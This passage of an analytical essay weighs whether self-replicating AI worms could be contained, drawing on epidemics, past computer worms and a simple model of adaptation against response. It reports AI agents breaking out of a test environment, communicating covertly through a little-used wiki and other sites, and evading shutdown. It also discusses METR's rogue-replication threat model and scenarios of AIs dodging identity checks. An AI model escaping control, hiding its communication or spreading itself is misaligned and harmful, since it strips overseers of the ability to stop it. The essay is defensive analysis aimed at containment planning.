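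Boudry expects feral AI to be very hard to eradicate, so he predicts only that its impact would be manageable. SARS and smallpox are therefore stronger successes than his argument requires. COVID-19 and Conficker are closer to the outcome he describes, and both did a great deal of harm before anyone could call them manageable.

A government can also change its goal during an outbreak. Thompson and colleagues suggest that strict measures may make sense for a limited time if the plan is to hold cases down until a vaccine is ready. New Zealand's border closure worked this way. The same restrictions would be much harder to justify if nobody expected a remedy.

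### What the successes had in common

In the outbreaks that people deliberately ended, they could find the cases, they had a measure that worked against the replicator in its form at the time, and enough people carried out that measure.

SARS and smallpox patients were visibly ill when they were most infectious. SARS cases were also concentrated in a few places. *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting* reports 188 cases in one outbreak across three Singapore hospitals and 90 in another at a single 249-bed hospital in Toronto. The Toronto hospital could stop admitting patients, close its outpatient clinics and quarantine people it had already discharged. Officials would have had no such place to act if the disease had spread mostly on buses.

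In Parag's model, defenders who can act only on the infections they observe must observe at least the familiar 1 − 1/R0 of them to control the spread. Thompson and colleagues note that widespread testing can make up for a lack of symptoms, but it has to be fast. If people isolate as soon as they feel ill, a larger share of the remaining transmission happens before symptoms. Defenders can therefore misread a rise in this share, θ, which may mean that isolation is working.

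In both the Omicron wave and the Congo outbreak of 2026, a measure no longer fit its target. People could see that both outbreaks were serious, but their vaccines were designed for a different variant or virus.

Often, though, a suitable measure existed but people did not use it widely enough, as with Slammer's patch and the Ebola vaccine in Congo in 2018. Thompson and colleagues point out that an outbreak may be controllable in a rich country but not in a poor one, and that uncontrolled spread in one place can restart it elsewhere. Similarly, neglected computers kept Conficker going.

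These conditions are easier to identify afterward than to predict. In January 2020, officials did not know how much COVID-19 transmission happened before symptoms. Luck can also replace a missing condition, as it did with WannaCry's kill switch. There are too few cases to tell how much of one condition would make up for the lack of another.

### Copying speed and adaptation speed

A replicator that copies itself quickly does not necessarily adapt quickly. Slammer made tens of thousands of copies in minutes but never adapted. Conficker changed only when its author rewrote it, and about 200 generations could have passed before the first rewrite.

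Viruses adapt through copying errors, so more infections give them more chances to change. Even so, the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 did not appear until most of a year after the first vaccinations, and variola never escaped its vaccine. The number of copies matters less if useful errors are very rare.

Guan and colleagues' worm spread far more slowly than Slammer, needing more than a day per generation, but unlike Slammer it could change its approach while attacking a single machine. When an attack kept failing, the software around the model made the model drop that idea and try another. The worm's success rates were similar against published software flaws (52%) and general weaknesses such as bad settings (55%). For the general weaknesses, it had no ready-made attack to adapt, so it had to work out a method for each machine.

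The worm queried the language model hundreds of times for each target, to examine the machine, choose a plan and write the attack. These queries made it flexible but slow. Guan and colleagues think this slowness gives defenders more time than they had against earlier worms, but expect that time to shrink as models and hardware improve. Faster hardware would speed up both copying and adaptation, whereas a faster Slammer could still have exploited only one vulnerability.

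The experiment did not fully measure adaptation time, because no defender closed a route and timed how long the worm took to find another. The closest figure is the 47 hours that OpenAI's agents took to get past a rebuilt system, though those agents may not have been replicators.

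## Whether an adapting AI could outpace organized defenders

There has been no direct test of how an AI worm would fare against organized defenders, so forecasts rest on indirect evidence, including the argument from epidemics. Its first three steps are that organized responses have cut epidemics short, that they worked because people learn faster than pathogens change, and that self-copying AI would face the same kind of defenders.

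### How much the responses achieved

The first step is true of SARS and smallpox, but some of the worst epidemics ended differently or have not ended.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed around 50 million people. Many American cities closed schools and banned gatherings, and those that acted early generally had lower peaks in deaths. These measures did not end the pandemic, which faded by about 1920 mainly because so many people had caught the virus and become immune. Descendants of the virus circulated for decades.

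HIV had been spreading among people for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981. Drugs now keep patients alive and, if taken reliably, stop them from passing on the virus, but about 40 million people still live with it.

In the isolation model used for SARS, both diseases were hard to control because people passed them on before they looked ill. An AI that copied itself quickly or stayed hidden would resemble these diseases more than SARS.

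We can't calculate a success rate for containment from the historical record, because famous epidemics are a poor sample. Outbreaks that health workers stop at three cases rarely become famous, so the record probably understates how often containment works. It also includes few replicators that spread with as little notice as HIV. The record shows that organized containment is possible, but it is weak evidence of the odds against something new.

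### Mutation and reasoning

The second step is weaker, because neither the SARS virus nor variola evolved to escape the measures that ended it. HIV is a better test because it adapts quickly. When patients took the early drugs one at a time, the virus often became resistant within months. Doctors overcame this resistance in the mid-1990s by prescribing three drugs together. Suppose one in 100,000 new virus particles happens to resist a given drug, and a patient produces ten billion particles a day. About 100,000 of each day's particles will resist that drug. If resistance to each drug arises independently, a particle that resists all three will appear only about once in 270 years.

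Combining three drugs works against HIV because a mutation that defeats only one of them helps the virus very little, so the virus can't develop resistance in stages. But a reasoning agent that gets past one barrier and fails at the next can remember how it passed the first and keep working on the second. Layers of security would therefore delay an AI less than combined drugs delay resistance in HIV. They would still slow it somewhat, and every failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice.

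An AI can also read what defenders publish, as Guan and colleagues' worm did when it looked up new flaws. It might prepare for countermeasures by keeping a backup method ready. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki to exchange information, leaving about 18,000 posts. Researchers then found at least ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorized communication. The agents may not have meant any of these as a backup, but closing the wiki would probably not have stopped them from communicating.

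Adapting by reasoning also has weaknesses. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to share blind spots, and an obstacle that stops one copy will often stop the rest. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, which gives the copies some diversity, but about ten of the 33 machines in Guan and colleagues' experiment still resisted attack for a week. Viruses in a large epidemic vary through random mutation, which may produce a solution that a reasoning agent would never consider.

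### What defenders of computers can do

The third step is that the defenders would be of the same kind. This understates what people can do to computers, such as patching millions of machines overnight.

The cheapest devices often lack this protection. Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one (*AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*). Central updating also carries risk. In 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. A rushed update against an AI worm could do similar damage.

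Defenders can also cut off the services an AI depends on. An agent that rents computers needs an account and a way to pay, and companies can block both. TechRadar describes a variant that Anthropic calls an API-based replicator, which uses stolen logins to run on a commercial company's model instead of carrying its own. That company can cancel the logins and read the agent's requests. The most capable models are therefore the easiest to cut off, as long as their makers keep control of the weights. Closing accounts would not stop a worm that runs an open-weight model on stolen machines.

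A third advantage is that defenders can study an exact copy of the replicator. Epidemiologists can't rerun an epidemic under a different policy, but someone who captures a complete AI worm can run it thousands of times on an isolated network to see how it responds to a countermeasure. If the worm switches to the same second method in most runs, defenders can block that method before the copies outside use it. This works less well if the captured machine holds only a small program that takes orders from a model elsewhere, or if the copies outside have learned things that the captured one has not.

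Rohlf suggests that developers could go further and build in weaknesses that let other computers recognize a model or limit what it can do, though he concedes that criminals could probably remove them. The chief executive of EquiStamp, the evaluation company, told Engadget that its work with the nonprofit FAR.AI found that "basically any strategy you Google" will remove a model's safeguards. Accidental weaknesses may last longer. Rohlf notes that nobody has a good answer to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads overrides its instructions, and a rogue agent exploring strangers' computers would read a lot of untrusted text.

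Finally, defenders can use AI themselves. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, thinks people may need to release their own agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. These agents would have to work on machines without the owners' permission, and their mistakes could spread as quickly as their repairs. Rohlf proposes that defenders use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, which avoids those problems but doesn't fix machines that their owners neglect.

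Defenders of computers therefore have better tools than health workers do, but they aren't necessarily better coordinated. The Ebola outbreaks in Congo showed that a good tool achieves little when people can't use it where the cases are.

### A model of adaptation against response

A simple model illustrates how the speed of adaptation and the speed of response combine. Its numbers are not estimates of any real AI.

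Suppose an AI spreads by one method at a time. Each method works for *d* days before defenders close it, and during that time the number of copies grows at a rate *r* per day. The AI then needs *a* days to find another method, while defenders remove copies at a rate *c* per day. Over one full cycle,

copies at the end = copies at the start × e^(r × d − c × a).

The number of copies falls from cycle to cycle if c × a is greater than r × d.

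Let *r* be 0.7, so copies double about once a day, a little faster than Anthropic's estimates for setting up a small model at the speed of TV boxes. Let *c* be 0.35, so defenders remove half the remaining copies every two days. If defenders take 5 days to close a method and the AI then takes 10 days to find the next, growth and removal cancel. The table starts with 1,000 copies and varies only those two times.

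| | *d* | *a* | Peak in the first cycle | End of the first cycle | End of the fourth cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 5 days | 10 days | 33,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defenders twice as fast | 2.5 days | 10 days | 5,800 | 170 | About 1 |
| AI twice as fast | 5 days | 5 days | 33,000 | 5,800 | 1.1 million |
| Both twice as fast | 2.5 days | 5 days | 5,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A modest change in either the defenders' response time or the AI's adaptation time can decide the outcome. If defenders halve their response time, the number of copies falls by about 83% each cycle, and hardly any remain after 50 days. If the AI halves its adaptation time instead, copies multiply nearly sixfold each cycle and pass a million in 40 days.

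The last row bears on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. If AI speeds up both equally, the long-run result is the same, but the peak is much lower because each method has less time to spread, so equal progress would slightly favor the defenders.

With these values of *r* and *c*, defenders win only if the AI's adaptation time is more than twice their response time. OpenAI's agents took 47 hours to get past a rebuilt system. Against an AI that fast, defenders would have to block each method within about 23 hours. The median organization takes 43 days to patch a known flaw fully, which would be enough only if the AI needed about three months to find each new method. Defenders can also block a method without patching. Registering WannaCry's web address took about seven hours, which would be fast enough against an AI that needed more than 14 hours to find each new method.

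The removal rate in the example favors defenders. After Code Red, most owners took 16 days to fix infected machines. If owners removed half the copies every 16 days, *c* would be only 0.043, and the AI's adaptation time would have to be 16 times the response time for the number of copies to decline. Quarantine by internet providers would help because it isolates an infected machine without waiting for its owner to fix it.

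The model leaves out several things, some of which favor the defenders:

- *Finite hosts.* At a rate of 0.7 a day, one copy would become more than ten trillion in 43 days, far more than there are computers. In reality the AI would run out of machines first, as Slammer did.
- *Extinction by chance.* When only a few copies remain, defenders may happen to remove them all before any finds a new method.
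- *Learning by defenders.* They may close the fourth method faster than the first, because they know what to look for and whom to call.
- *Methods found before the old one closes.* If the AI always has another method ready, *a* is effectively zero and copies never decline.

The last omission matters most because Guan and colleagues' worm already exploited many kinds of weakness, so fixing one would only have slowed it. Defenders would have to close enough routes at the same time to bring R below 1, which resembles treating HIV with three drugs at once.

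### Where the copies would run

Experts disagree most sharply over computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that an AI takeover of the internet was "completely unrealistic" for now, because the smartest models need huge data centers and few places in the world could host them. He said he would worry more if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself onto other systems.

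The 2026 experiments supply some of that evidence, but only for smaller models. Thickstun's position is sound as long as the models that fit on cheap devices can't reliably copy themselves. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that future systems might take over processors in data centers, which would remove the limit on model size. Anthropic's experiments did not show an AI doing this.

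Besides raising the hardware problem, Rohlf argued in 2024 that an AI can study its own surroundings closely but can't see inside a distant target, so finding new flaws there is slow and unreliable. In the model, this would make *a* long. He thought an AI was more likely to break out of the isolated environment where its owner was running it than to find new flaws in a distant target.

Events have partly supported Rohlf. OpenAI's agents did break out of their test environment, and the previously unknown flaws they found were in software running inside it. But many companies use the same software, so what an agent learns in its own environment may also work elsewhere. An agent can also download widely used programs and study them without accessing a target's systems. Rohlf's objection is stronger for systems that only one organization uses.

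An AI could also pay for the computers it runs on. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told the Associated Press that an agent might arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and the people paying for the hardware might not know it was there.

METR examined this possibility in its 2024 analysis of "rogue replication". In that threat model, AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, for example through online scams, and spend it on computing power for more copies. They spread the copies across many hidden sites so the authorities can't shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Its conclusion depends on the agents being able to buy computing power faster than investigators can find and seize it.

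Rohlf agrees that money would be available. He points out that North Korea alone stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, and that the threat of arrest would not deter an AI. But legal income would support only slow growth. If each copy earned 20% more than its monthly rent and spent the surplus on new copies, the population would grow by 20% a month, or about 0.6% a day. With *a* at 10 days and *c* at 0.35, defenders could take more than a year and a half to close each method and still break even.

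Rising compute prices could further slow the spread of a self-copying AI. Clark reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if AI could fully replace a software engineer, an H100 processor should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. Rogue copies would then have to outbid paying customers. Crime could be much more profitable than honest work, so METR's threat model is most plausible for agents that steal or commit fraud, but those crimes would also attract more attention.

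Ånestrand's *AI 2027* (2025), a variation on the forecast of the same name, imagines how the renting route might develop. In this scenario, someone releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model in mid-2026. About 100,000 rogue copies are running by November, a million by early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Most of them earn money, often for the people who launched them. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centers. Governments also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, but the AIs get around the checks with stolen identities, bribes and hacking.

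If that first wave began with a single copy, it doubled about every nine days, far more slowly than in the example above. The copies win because governments need months to respond and the AIs easily evade each new rule. So the scenario depends on a long *d*, a short *a*, and cloud companies that profit from ignoring the copies. Its timing already looks too early, since Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous self-replicating AI existed yet, but that doesn't refute the mechanism.

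Other published scenarios give the AI greater advantages. In some, a much more capable system escapes unnoticed, so defenders have almost no time to respond. In another, governments try to lock down the internet but mainly cut off the companies that obey, while many of the AI's networks keep running. These scenarios can help find weak points in a plan, but their outcomes depend on speeds that their writers chose.

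### How fast defenders would react

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted by Franzen). The forecast assumes that AI's adaptation time will fall much faster than defenders' response time over the next year, and that the swarm could find enough computing power outside its developer's data centers, which the July agents never had to do.

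Anthropic's report a month later described slower spread. Any worm built from small models would probably take days to double in number, according to Scripps News. Such a botnet could be very hard to remove even if it controlled far less than the whole internet.

Some security experts think the July attack is better evidence of careless defense than of powerful AI. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told the Associated Press that OpenAI's test environment was extremely lax and that the agents did what they had been trained to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack a case of negligence. If they are right, the AI companies could shorten *d* a great deal by taking ordinary care.

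The Associated Press notes that large companies can strengthen their defenses quickly, but schools, hospitals and water systems can take years. An AI looking for machines to copy itself onto could start with those that are less well defended.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. But it did not think that agents in February and March 2026 could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes both judgments and METR's warning that the risk could increase rapidly.

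METR's reassuring conclusion depends on a short *d* and a high *c*, which are realistic when one company owns every machine. Even so, OpenAI took nine days in July to find the last running version of the model it was trying to stop. If an AI were running on stolen machines in many countries, investigators would need help from thousands of owners.

According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 similarly found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It described the risk as unusually ambiguous.

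Governments may be the slowest defenders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The comparison is fair for legislation, but the quickest responses to worms came from network operators and individual researchers who did not wait for a law. Governments can help by giving such people permission to act in advance and by settling who may disconnect whom. The Conficker Working Group lost time because some registries wanted a court order before acting.

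Amodei's proposal to slow the improvement of AI models would help in a different way, by delaying the fall in *a* and giving defenders more time to work on *d*. So far Anthropic has committed only to giving outside evaluators permanent access, which could speed up detection but does not by itself slow the improvement of models.

Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, expects less change. He told Engadget that AI would change "the economics between attackers and defenders" and that even misbehaving agents would struggle against well-secured devices. He recommends patching, isolation and good passwords. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices, one of the regulations that Anthropic cites as a model. Bailey's view depends on people starting to take precautions that security experts have urged for decades.

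### Preparing for containment to fail

Anthropic's researchers wrote that people should make it harder for replicators to spread and also prepare for a world that can't get rid of them, according to 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for living with replicators that can't be eliminated, and it considers only catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly or impossible.

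His response has two stages. *Containment* stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it needs, such as data centers, networks and electricity. *Threat neutralization* then removes the remaining copies before anyone restores those services. The order matters because an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. If copies double daily, one surviving copy could become a million within 20 days of the network coming back. Smallpox workers faced a milder form of this problem and spent two years checking for hidden cases after the last known one.

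For AI accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. For AIs that deliberately resist control, he proposes steps that people authorize one at a time, escalating from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down networks. The most extreme steps include cutting off power and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

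Each choice is sensible alone, but together they mean that the opponent that adapts fastest meets the slowest response. A false alarm that shuts down a national network would do great harm, so Gruetzemacher has good reason to want human approval. Yet under the model above, a delay of several days for deliberation could decide the outcome. He leaves detection and verification out of his framework and says that response should still work if they perform poorly, though he accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. One compromise would be to automate small, reversible measures, such as disconnecting a suspicious machine for an hour, and require human approval only for drastic ones.

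The most practical part of his plan is resilience. If hospitals, food suppliers and power companies could keep working through a network shutdown, leaders would be more willing to order one early, when it could still be brief. In the model, backup systems would shorten *d* even if AI detection did not improve. They would also help in an ordinary cyberattack or a storm.

Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong preparations would deter an AI from trying to take control. That might work on a system that estimates its chances of success before acting, but it would have no effect on a worm programmed to copy itself regardless.
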